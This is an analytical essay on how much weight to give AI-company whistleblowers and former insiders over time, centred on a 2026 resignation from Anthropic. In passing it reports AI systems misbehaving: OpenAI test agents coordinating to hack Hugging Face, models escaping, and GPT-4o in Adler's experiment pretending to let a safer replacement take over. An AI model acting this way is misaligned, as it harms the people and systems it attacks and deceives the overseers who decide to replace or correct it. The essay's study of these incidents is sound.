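No public dataset seems to record both how long whistleblowers had been out of their organizations when they spoke and whether they turned out to be right. Beri and Baker measured the time from discovering wrongdoing to first reporting it, not the time from leaving to speaking out. Weisband and Franck put an official who spoke on the day of leaving in the same category as one who spoke 23 months later, and would have counted someone who waited three years as having stayed silent. The directors mostly made their criticisms as they left, when their knowledge was still current.

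Online employer reviews separate current from former staff. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) found that companies whose ratings improved later had better stock returns than companies whose ratings declined. The effect was concentrated in reviews by current employees, and it came from changing opinions of senior management and career opportunities, not work-life balance. This is what one would expect if former employees know less about how a company is changing.

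But it only weakly supports that idea. Lou (2022), in *Two Essays on Firm Value and Hedge Funds' Activism Impact*, found the opposite, that companies with declining satisfaction did better than those with improving satisfaction. Also, most people who review a former employer left for ordinary reasons, and share prices may not respond to a danger that falls mainly on the public.

The whistleblower cases give a rough idea of how long a problem lasts, which limits how quickly a warning about it goes out of date. In 80% of the cases, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. In the 19 of these with a known end date, it lasted a median of three years. If problems like these end at a constant rate, as in the ageing model, a warning about one of them has a half-life of three years. It would keep about 79% of its effect after one year and 63% after two.

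That is slower than either half-life in the earlier example, and it may be too slow for AI. Long-running wrongdoing gives people more chances to notice it, so the sample probably overrepresents it. On the other hand, some of the problems might have lasted longer if nobody had reported them. Most of the organisations also had over 10,000 employees, and few are likely to have replaced their main product as often as an AI company replaces its best model. By comparison, the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters lasted eleven months.

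## A resignation from Anthropic and the colleagues who stayed

Records of past whistleblowers mostly cover one person at a time, so they don't allow a comparison between a critic who left and colleagues who stayed. The closest comparison comes from Anthropic in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and, within hours, people who still worked there were agreeing with much of it.

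### What Coxon said and what he gave up

Coxon, who was 27, published seven posts on X on the evening of Tuesday 8 September, California time. He had spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he wrote, but they felt they must be the first to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blogger's account of the week, quotes him as adding that executives "express fear privately" while choosing more sensible-sounding words for the press.

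Coxon thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he claimed the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure on it, not that it was fake. He said he was leaving the industry. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that he urged other researchers to consider using the moment to "call for different conditions".

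Coxon told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees have to stay for six before any of their shares vest. Anthropic was reportedly aiming to list on the stock market as early as mid-October, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Waiting until November could have earned him a lot of money. Mills noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, when their shares had presumably vested. Coxon's decision to leave before his own shares vested is good evidence of his sincerity.

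Coxon kept his OpenAI shares, which gave him a possible reason to damage Anthropic. But he criticized OpenAI at least as harshly, and a ban on more capable models would probably have made those shares worth less.

Other facts weaken his testimony more. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and anyone who trusts his warning has to give that remark some weight too, although a pretraining researcher may not see many of the relevant decisions in four months. He did tell Mills that exaggerated fear of OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pushing ahead.

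By his own dates, Coxon's knowledge of OpenAI was about four months old when he resigned. He had left the company before July, when news broke that OpenAI models under test had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and before OpenAI began training a model more powerful than Astra on 28 August. Under the six-month half-life used as an example earlier, his statements about conditions there would have lost more than a third of their effect before his first post.

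He told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months. Paddo repeats two claims that conflict with this, a Daily Caller report that he joined in July and critics' claim that he stayed only six weeks. A shorter stay would mean that he saw less of Anthropic, but also that his knowledge of OpenAI was more recent.

### What his colleagues added

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the timestamps encoded in the posts' addresses on X. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what its developers intend) and was not clearly on track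 to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted a thread in a personal capacity about five hours after Hubinger. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. He wrote that developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win. He added that existing methods can nudge models towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. In so far as there is a plan, he said, it is to make models good enough at alignment to train their successors better than people can train today's models.

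Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Coxon's knowledge of OpenAI was dated, but statements from the company's own staff partly made up for that. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had warned a day before the resignation that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI, and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. After Coxon's posts, two OpenAI safety staff wrote, also in a personal capacity, that the companies should slow down, according to paddo.

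The three Anthropic colleagues who replied clearly confirmed that people inside the company are frightened, and two of them said that nobody there yet knows how to make much more powerful models safe. They did not clearly confirm Coxon's accusation that both companies had acted irresponsibly. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with that accusation. Marks explained why developers continue despite the danger, but did not say they were wrong to. The phrase "broadly accurate" may or may not cover the accusation.

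These statements should sway an outsider more on some claims than on others. Hubinger is an excellent witness to his own fear and a very good one on whether Anthropic has a plan, because working on that problem is his job. His 10% estimate is much weaker evidence of what will happen. The Next Web described it as a personal estimate and noted that many serious researchers give far lower ones. A figure like his also doesn't seem to require secret information. Nolan compared it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI.

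### How Anthropic answered

Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press. Paddo reported that Anthropic later told CBS in a statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and that OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went much further. On 12 September he published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which began with AI that improves itself and the attack on Hugging Face, two concerns Coxon had also raised. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reported. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he also said the industry had lied about AI's risks for too long, which is close to Coxon's charge that executives tone down their fears for the press. After these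 statements, Anthropic could hardly dismiss Coxon as a bitter former employee.

Amodei agreed with Coxon mostly about the danger. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress. Coxon also objected to private companies making such decisions at all. paddo complained that Amodei's essay still left Anthropic to set its own pace, and saw his agreement with Coxon as a way of keeping control. Amodei's response also resembles that of George Ball's colleagues in Washington, who listened warmly to his doubts about Vietnam and then escalated the war. But agreement from leaders can have consequences too. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that within days Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down.

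Pachocki had already said he expected developers to slow down, and Amodei may have been working on his essay for some time. Coxon's resignation may have affected when these executives spoke and how bluntly, but we can't tell from the order of events whether they would have spoken anyway.

### What leaving and staying each contributed

Coxon's resignation gave the others something to reply to. Hubinger and Marks could have posted the same words a week earlier, and Marks had already signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI development, but a resignation is news and is easy to explain in a headline. Sceptics have long thought that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, as Huamani noted. An employee with shares could be doing the same, but that suspicion fits Coxon less well because he had just given up his shares, and with them his chance to profit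 from Anthropic's hype.

Coxon's colleagues still had inside access and held jobs more relevant to his claims. He had trained models, but making them safe wasn't his job, and a critic could easily have said that he didn't know what the safety teams were planning. That objection no longer worked once the head of alignment science had said there was no plan. Staying also protected Hubinger from the most common attack on people who quit, that they are disgruntled. The Next Web observed that his statement was "not a leak, a disgruntled exit, or an out-of-context clip".

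The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he recalled that former employees had made claims like Coxon's before, and said he was surprised to hear them from people still at the company. This fits the idea that a warning from a current employee carries extra weight, though Newport is only one reader. The replies convinced him that Anthropic's staff believe the warning, but he doesn't accept it himself. He thinks that agents built on language models can't become superintelligent on their own, and that the real danger comes from companies giving unsupervised agents hacking tools.

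They also made Newport angry. As he saw it, employees of an American company had announced that they were building something they thought could kill everyone and had no interest in stopping. Marks had explained that he works on safety at Anthropic because he hopes to make that outcome less likely, but this didn't satisfy Newport, who suggested that a boycott would be a good start. Employees who give this kind of warning have to explain why they stay. Coxon had resigned, and could only be asked about having worked there in the past. An audience may therefore see a current employee as better informed than a former one, but also as more to blame.

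The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of staying. Hubinger was more senior than Coxon and worked on the problem in question, so people might have taken him more seriously even if he had been the one to resign. He was also responding to someone else, and most people probably read about the two together. Nobody knows how the public would have reacted to his estimate on its own, or to Coxon's posts if everyone at Anthropic had kept quiet.

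Anthropic has also long presented itself as the company most worried about AI, so an employee who says that AI could kill people is not straying far from its message. The same post might be riskier at a company that talks less about extinction, and if so, it would be stronger evidence. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan for superintelligence, made shortly before Anthropic hoped to sell shares to the public, was probably riskier than the percentage he gave and deserves more weight.

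The three replies aren't fully independent evidence either. An undated profile, *Joe Benton*, on the website of the research training programme MATS lists Benton as a member of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which Hubinger leads. Like officials who resign together, close colleagues may have persuaded one another.

### A hundred million views

Coxon's announcement spread far more widely than earlier ones. Lichtenberg reported that Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. According to paddo, Coxon's announcement had 169 million views, about 28 times as many, by 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon's first post.

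An earlier resignation from Anthropic is a closer comparison. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research Team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter that described the world as being in peril and announced a plan to study poetry, according to *AI Researchers Resign From Anthropic and OpenAI Citing Safety Concerns*. The letter got about a million views and 5,000 reposts in 48 hours, while Coxon's first post had 164,000 reposts after five days. Sharma would seem the better witness on safety, since the team's job included stopping Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But the letter was cryptic and ended with a poem, and people online mocked it, according to The Frontair View's *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First*. That blog argued that Mythos, which Anthropic announced two months later, had proved Sharma right. However, such a cryptic letter is hard to prove right or wrong,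 whereas Coxon made definite claims that colleagues could confirm.

Paddo thinks the colleagues made the difference, because people inside the companies had stayed silent after earlier resignations. Hubinger did reply early enough to have helped the post spread overnight, when, by Huamani's account, it passed 100 million. But people inside may also have replied because the post was already spreading. Coxon also had help from the press. According to Paddo, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and three accounts focused on AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes of its appearance. Paddo considered this an ordinary press embargo. The timing shows planning, but has no bearing on whether Coxon was telling the truth.

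Lichtenberg offered two other explanations. One is public anger over the data centres that AI companies need. Several polling and tracking organisations found that American opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma left. By September, Gallup and another poll each found at least 71% opposition to a local data centre, and 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about rising electricity rates. Coxon was addressing people who already disliked the industry, some for reasons unrelated to extinction, whereas Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's risks, had no such anger to draw on.

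This can't be the whole explanation, because the July employee letter reached much the same public and, according to Lichtenberg, provoked a weaker political reaction. After Coxon's posts, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats and already wanted a pause in AI development, promised a bill to impose one. The summer's incidents with escaping models may also have made people more willing to listen.

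Lichtenberg's other explanation is a cascade, in which attention attracts more attention. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whatever the evidence. In an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement and copy what others seem to think. Small accidents, such as which accounts share a post first, can determine which of two nearly identical warnings spreads widely. Lichtenberg pointed out that a true warning can set off a cascade as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

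Mowshowitz, as quoted by paddo, described the replies from employees as a different kind of cascade, a preference cascade, in which people reveal beliefs they already held once it seems safe. Each reply is new information if Hubinger and Marks were finally saying in public what they had long thought, but their agreement would add almost nothing if they had merely copied Coxon. Marks's signature on the July letter suggests that his worry was older than Coxon's posts, and Pachocki spoke before Coxon did. The same reasoning does not apply to the millions of people who shared the thread, because most of them had no inside knowledge to reveal.

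View counts measure how often X displayed a post, so they can't show how many people believed it. The polls Lichtenberg cited were about data centres, not Coxon or his warning. Some of the attention was also scornful. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* called his message "not-at-all breaking news" and marvelled at the size of the reaction. It also noted that Coxon had acknowledged he wasn't revealing secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

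That leaves little in his warning to go out of date, but it also means that having worked at Anthropic adds less to it.

### From interviews to testimony

Coxon spent the following weeks giving interviews. On 10 September he said that AI was safe for people to use today but could threaten humanity as it grew more powerful, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough* (2026). A week later he appeared on PBS, after OpenAI disclosed six new cases of worrying or unexpected behaviour by its models (PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026)). Events like these kept his warning topical even if he knew nothing new about the companies.

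On 5 October, Jacob Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Stan (2026) reported in *'More likely than not that humanity loses control'* that he came voluntarily and in person. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to send people only after council speaker Julie Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Two other former AI researchers testified remotely.

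Coxon told the council that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction. His departure four weeks earlier hardly affects that forecast. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. His knowledge of this was recent for Anthropic but about five months old for OpenAI, and working habits can change quickly when a new model arrives. The hearing was a good place to make such a claim because Anthropic had sent Logan Graham, the head of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, and members could ask him whether it was still true.

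The hearing also showed that current employees can be much less forthcoming when they speak for their employer. Menin asked the representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to put a number on the worst-case risk, and none did. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of these was remotely acceptable. ABC News reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Hubinger had volunteered a figure four weeks earlier in a reply on X. An official representative has at least as much access as a colleague who posts in a personal capacity, but has to consider how each answer will affect the company.

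Menin seems to have valued insiders whether or not they had left. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that she invited current and former employees to come forward, publicly or in confidence. One of the bills would give whistleblowers part of any fines that AI companies paid because of their reports. This reward could partly replace the equity people lose by resigning, but it would also give critics a financial motive that Coxon didn't have.

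Critics of Coxon in September mainly said that he had spent too little time at Anthropic and had said nothing new. Accusations about the funding of AI safety fellowships also circulated, but paddo found them weak. A complaint that his knowledge of Anthropic was out of date would have made little sense in the week he resigned, but it would be fairer in early December, nearly three months later. That is slightly longer than the 2.5-month head start that Buck thinks a job at an AI company gives, and Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about four months. If the effect of his word halved every six months, it would by then have kept about 71% of its original effect on conditions at Anthropic and about 45% on OpenAI. People who wanted to know what was happening inside Anthropic that month had better sources than Coxon, since METR's evaluators had published their findings from inside the company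 and Mills had reported what unnamed insiders were saying about the newest models.

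## Former insiders followed over months and years

By early December 2026, Coxon had been out of the industry for only three months. Five other well-known people left between May 2023 and November 2024, so most of what they knew about unreleased models had lost its value by then. Their later careers show what a critic can still offer without current inside knowledge.

### Hinton's scientific reputation

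Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure was barely a protest. He warned that AI might become more intelligent than people much sooner than he had expected, and that people might then lose control of it.

A listener can assess this warning without knowing what Google was doing in 2023. Hinton's authority comes from helping to invent the methods behind modern AI, for which he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In October 2024, seventeen months after he left Google, he also shared the Nobel Prize in Physics, so his credibility probably rose while his knowledge of Google was going out of date.

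Bengio and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, provide a rough comparison. Bengio made his career at a university and gives similar warnings, so a scientist of that rank can get a hearing without having quit an AI company. LeCun, who spent more than a decade at Meta, thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. Scientific reputation can't settle which of them is right. Leaving Google did help Hinton in one way, because nobody could say after that that he was promoting his employer's products.

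Politicians still wanted to hear from Hinton 40 months after he left Google. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged for him to brief senators privately on 16 September 2026, along with the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Of the three, only Cotra, through her work at METR, was close to recent evidence from inside a company.

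### Kokotajlo's forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI, left in April 2024. He told senators that he left partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and partly to speak more freely (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). At first he mainly gave evidence about OpenAI. In August 2024 he said that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) repeated this count five months later. The count still holds for that summer, but new hires could soon have made it a poor description of the company.

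Kokotajlo then became much better known as a forecaster, a career he had started before he had any inside access. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of how AI might develop. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that a reader who missed the date could mistake the 2021 post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. Alexander is not neutral, because he helped Kokotajlo write the next forecast. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the 2021 post and limited what he could speculate about in public, so the promised sequel had to wait until he left.

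The sequel, *AI 2027*, came out in April 2025, about a year after he resigned. It is a detailed story in which a leading company automates its own research and soon has AI far more capable than people. By then, his experience at OpenAI was one of several sources he and his co-authors drew on, along with trends, war games, expert advice and their earlier forecasts.

The authors have since changed their dates more than once. FutureSearch, a forecasting group whose members had studied the models behind *AI 2027*, had expected slower progress from the start. It tracked forecasts for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company does, but much faster and more cheaply. During 2025 Kokotajlo and two colleagues moved towards FutureSearch's later dates, and in early 2026 he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved back towards earlier ones. The Guardian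 covered the delay in January 2026 under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", which is listed in the references of *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

Three months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, he brought forward a similar forecast of when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. By September he was telling senators there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the entire research process by the end of 2028.

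A forecaster who keeps changing the date as new evidence arrives deserves more trust than one who ignores the evidence. It is fairer to criticize the size of the changes than to mock the forecaster for making them. If three months of news can move a median by 18 months, the exact year is too unreliable to plan around.

A forecasting record can partly replace inside access when the claim is a forecast. Anyone can check old predictions against events, and the record grows as inside knowledge goes out of date. But luck can also produce a good record. Suppose 200 people had published detailed forecasts in 2021, and each had a 2% chance of looking prescient by luck. About four of them would, and people would remember those four. Kokotajlo's later work is less open to this objection because people were already watching when he published it. In February 2026 he and Lifland also graded *AI 2027*'s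 predictions for 2025, though self-grading is weaker evidence than grading by a critic. The review is one of several on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit Kokotajlo now leads.

A former insider's good record is much less useful for finding out what a company is doing now. At the Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Kokotajlo testified alongside METR's president, Chris Painter, whose staff had investigated the Hugging Face attack from inside OpenAI. Painter told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test, that roughly 1,200 had joined a shared message board, and that around 700 had taken part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Kokotajlo, by contrast, mostly described where such incidents might lead.

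When Kokotajlo did talk about present conditions, he relied on other people. To support the claim that researchers are losing track of their own systems, he quoted Dan Selsam of OpenAI, who had written publicly that he "barely" looks at raw code any more. He cited "recent estimates" of how much computing power OpenAI and Anthropic use for research. As an outsider, he could say only that the agents in the attack had "apparently" gone through some alignment training.

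Kokotajlo was sensible to quote Selsam. He had been away from OpenAI for 29 months, and with the six-month half-life used earlier, his own testimony about conditions there would have kept only about 3.5% of its original effect. Even with a 24-month half-life, it would have kept 43%. Selsam's statement was recent, and senators could read all of it if they suspected Kokotajlo of quoting selectively.

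### Leike's move to a rival

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. He resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by asking the remaining staff to change the culture and told them "I am counting on you", as Fortune (2024) reported. He evidently hoped his exit would encourage them to speak up. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved his team.

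That month, half a dozen sources familiar with the team backed up part of his account. They told Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of the company's computing power it had promised, as Nolan (2025) recalled in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. This corroboration had to come quickly because once a company breaks up a team, the people who could confirm what happened to it scatter, and some sign contracts that restrict what they can say.

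Within two weeks Leike had joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. He is the only one of the five who regained daily access to a leading company's unreleased models. He also gained a conflict of interest, because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and researchers, and its staff usually hold shares. Conflicts like this made people doubt a claim in the experiment by Barnes and colleagues. The conflict is less of a problem for Leike's original thread than for anything he might say about OpenAI now, since he posted the thread before the move, although he may already have been talking to Anthropic.

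Leike's new job also gives him little current knowledge of OpenAI. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, left for Anthropic in the same year and later became chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company. After the attack on Hugging Face, he had to ask on X for a detailed transcript and whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking, according to Fortune (2026). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, also had to call on the company publicly to share more. If neither of them can find out privately, Leike probably can't either.

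Leike has up-to-date experience of how a frontier company trains and tests its models, which should help him notice when a rival's public claim is technically implausible. But that experience doesn't show him whether OpenAI's managers still put products first.

The move also showed that Leike's complaint was about how OpenAI built frontier models, since he was willing to keep working for a company that builds them. Coxon left the industry altogether, which makes his exit better evidence of alarm about AI in general.

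### Brundage and the release of GPT-2

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he would leave OpenAI that Friday, after more than six years. He said the limits on what he could publish had become too much, that he wanted to be less biased, and that he had already told the executives and the board most of what he thought they needed to do. He also said neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AI that could match people at most work, but he doubted OpenAI's leaders would disagree.

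When Brundage left, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was confident that he would "continue to raise the bar" for policymaking, according to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024). Meyer guessed at a less flattering reason for his departure, that his job had shrunk as OpenAI hired senior people above him. OpenAI's friendly farewell would have made it hard for the company to call him disgruntled a few months later.

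In March 2025 he gave OpenAI a reason to do so. The company had published a post called *How we think about safety and alignment*, which discussed its 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. The post treated that caution as excessive and attributed it to a belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap, so that the company had to treat even weak systems as practice for it.

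Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about the release, disputed this. He wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, exactly as its current philosophy of gradual release recommends. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution at the time. He said none of it depended on expecting a sudden leap. According to Nolan, OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

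His evidence was six years old but had lost almost none of its value. The staged release is on the public record, and nothing OpenAI has done since changes why its staff chose it. His testimony is more useful now than it would have been in 2019, because nobody was disputing the history then. OpenAI had also lost many of the people who could have corrected the post before it appeared.

Brundage's account still calls for caution. He had helped plan the release, so he was defending his own work. He also knows his own reasons better than other people's, and some colleagues may well have been thinking about a sudden leap. Other participants' accounts, or messages from 2019, could settle the point better than his account can.

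His claims about the present were less certain. He thought the post set up a burden of proof under which OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, but outsiders could have read the public text the same way. He seems to have recognized the limits of his knowledge, because Nolan reported that he wrote that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking colleagues why the post took the form it did.

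When Brundage left OpenAI, the company offered to make up some of the loss by giving his next project money, free use of its models and early access to new ones. It would have no right to review what he published. At the time, he had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or at least appear to. He also expected some people to dismiss him as too sympathetic to industry and others to do so because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an institute that argues for independent audits of AI companies. The public will depend less on former insiders like him if such audits become normal.

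### What Adler draws on

Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years and led teams including the one that tested its models for dangerous capabilities. He announced his departure on 27 January 2025. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development", that the race to build human-level AI was a very risky gamble, and that no laboratory had solved alignment. He did not accuse OpenAI of anything specific.

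He had actually left in mid-November, as BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits* pointed out. His knowledge was about ten weeks old when the public first heard from him, roughly the 2.5 months that Buck thinks a job at an AI company is worth. The delay hardly mattered for what he said, but would have mattered a lot if he had been describing an unreleased model.

Some of his later criticism rests on memory. He was one of 12 former employees who filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and he discussed the company's culture and its control by a nonprofit in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. The 12 can check one another's recollections of what OpenAI told them about the nonprofit when they joined. In an October 2025 essay for The New York Times, he recalled finding in 2021 that many people were using OpenAI's models for erotic role-play. He needed OpenAI's data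 to assess its more recent claim to have dealt with users' mental health problems, and he asked the company to publish evidence.

Adler also ran his own tests. In June 2025 he published an experiment in which GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, acted as software that people relied on for their safety. The model could either let a safer program replace it or only pretend to. It pretended up to 72% of the time, but only 18% when he framed the situation differently. Other people can repeat a test like this, so they don't have to rely on a former employee's word. But he could test only publicly available models, and he didn't find the behaviour in o3, a more advanced model that OpenAI had already released.

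Public documents are his other main source. Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler* lists among his essays *OpenAI's rogue-hacking investigation leaves major questions unanswered*. He concedes in the title that he doesn't know the answers. But someone who used to run a company's dangerous-capability tests should be good at noticing which questions an official account leaves out, and that skill goes out of date much more slowly than knowledge of any particular model.

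Some of Adler's writing doesn't require a background at OpenAI. In August 2025, nine months after leaving, he published an essay that used animals to help readers understand superintelligence. A philosopher could have written on the same subject, and readers can judge the argument without knowing where he used to work.

### Substitutes for inside access

None of these substitutes shows what the company is now doing in private. Former insiders can learn a little of this from friends who still work there. Kokotajlo, for example, has said that security staff at major AI companies tell him they assume China has already got into their systems. Such remarks reach the public second-hand and without names, so they are hard to check.

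Outside investigators can do better if the company lets them. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the review to roughly the week of the attack and excluded a separate compromise of its own infrastructure, and that the investigators had only a few days in its offices. Kokotajlo compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to investigate one death but forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

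Even so, Painter learned facts in those few days that nobody who had left OpenAI two years earlier could have supplied. In November OpenAI went further and announced a pilot with embedded evaluators from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who get employee-like access to assess a company. The rules in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover discussions with employees, secure on-site workspaces, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

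An embedded evaluator knows more about current models than a former employee does, and has less reason to hold a grudge. But evaluators work within an agreed scope, while employees come across things that nobody planned to show them. Former insiders such as Adler or Brundage can use that experience to suggest where evaluators should look.

### Whether influence fades

The table compares what each person's public claims mainly rested on as time passed.

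| | First weeks after leaving | Rest of the first year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Scientific judgement | Scientific judgement | Scientific judgement, with a Nobel Prize |
| Kokotajlo | Memory of OpenAI | Memory of OpenAI, then *AI 2027* | Forecasts, public incidents and a current employee's published words |
| Leike | Memory of disputes with OpenAI's leaders | Work inside Anthropic | Work inside Anthropic |
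| Brundage | His overall view of OpenAI's readiness | Memory of the GPT-2 release | The case for independent audits |
| Adler | Nothing public until about week ten | Memory, a court brief and tests of released models | Public documents and general arguments |

Hinton's basis for speaking hardly changed, because he never relied on knowledge of Google. The other four found a new basis within about a year, roughly as one would expect if inside knowledge of models loses most of its value in that time.

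There is no clear sign that their influence fell. New York's council subpoenaed Kokotajlo two and a half years after he left OpenAI, and he told it that safety fixes may be "duct tape that will fall off later". Gioino's report on the hearing, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026), had a headline that combined this phrase with Coxon's prediction and called both men "former AI insiders". Coxon had left four weeks earlier, but the headline did not show which of them had worked inside an AI company that year.

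Alex Turner, the third former researcher at the hearing, said he had tried to stop Google's deal with the Pentagon by sending 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind. He said Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing those pages, as Stan reported. His testimony is more durable than that of the other two researchers, and could still be useful in ten years if a copy of the pages survives.

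Invitations are a poor measure of influence, though. Politicians became much more interested in AI during 2026, so critics could have grown less persuasive and still received more invitations. A recent departure also seems to attract attention that an old one can't. Fortune (2026) said Coxon's warning about AI might be the first to go truly mainstream, although Hinton had been giving a similar warning for three years.

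The bigger problem is that these five are easy to follow because people still listen to them, so their cases can't show how often former insiders lose their audience. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of OpenAI's long-term risk staff had left by August 2024, and the public has never heard of most of them. Some may have tried to warn people and failed, and others may never have wanted to speak. Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with Leike and left at the same time, had not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety by January 2025, according to Nolan.

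The five also had unusual advantages. Hinton was already famous, Kokotajlo had made a successful forecast, and Leike and Brundage had led teams. A junior engineer with equally good evidence might get interviews for a week and then none. To test this, someone would have to list everyone who left an AI company's safety teams in a given year, before knowing what became of them, and then record who was still being quoted two years later and on what subject.

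## How companies restrict and answer former employees

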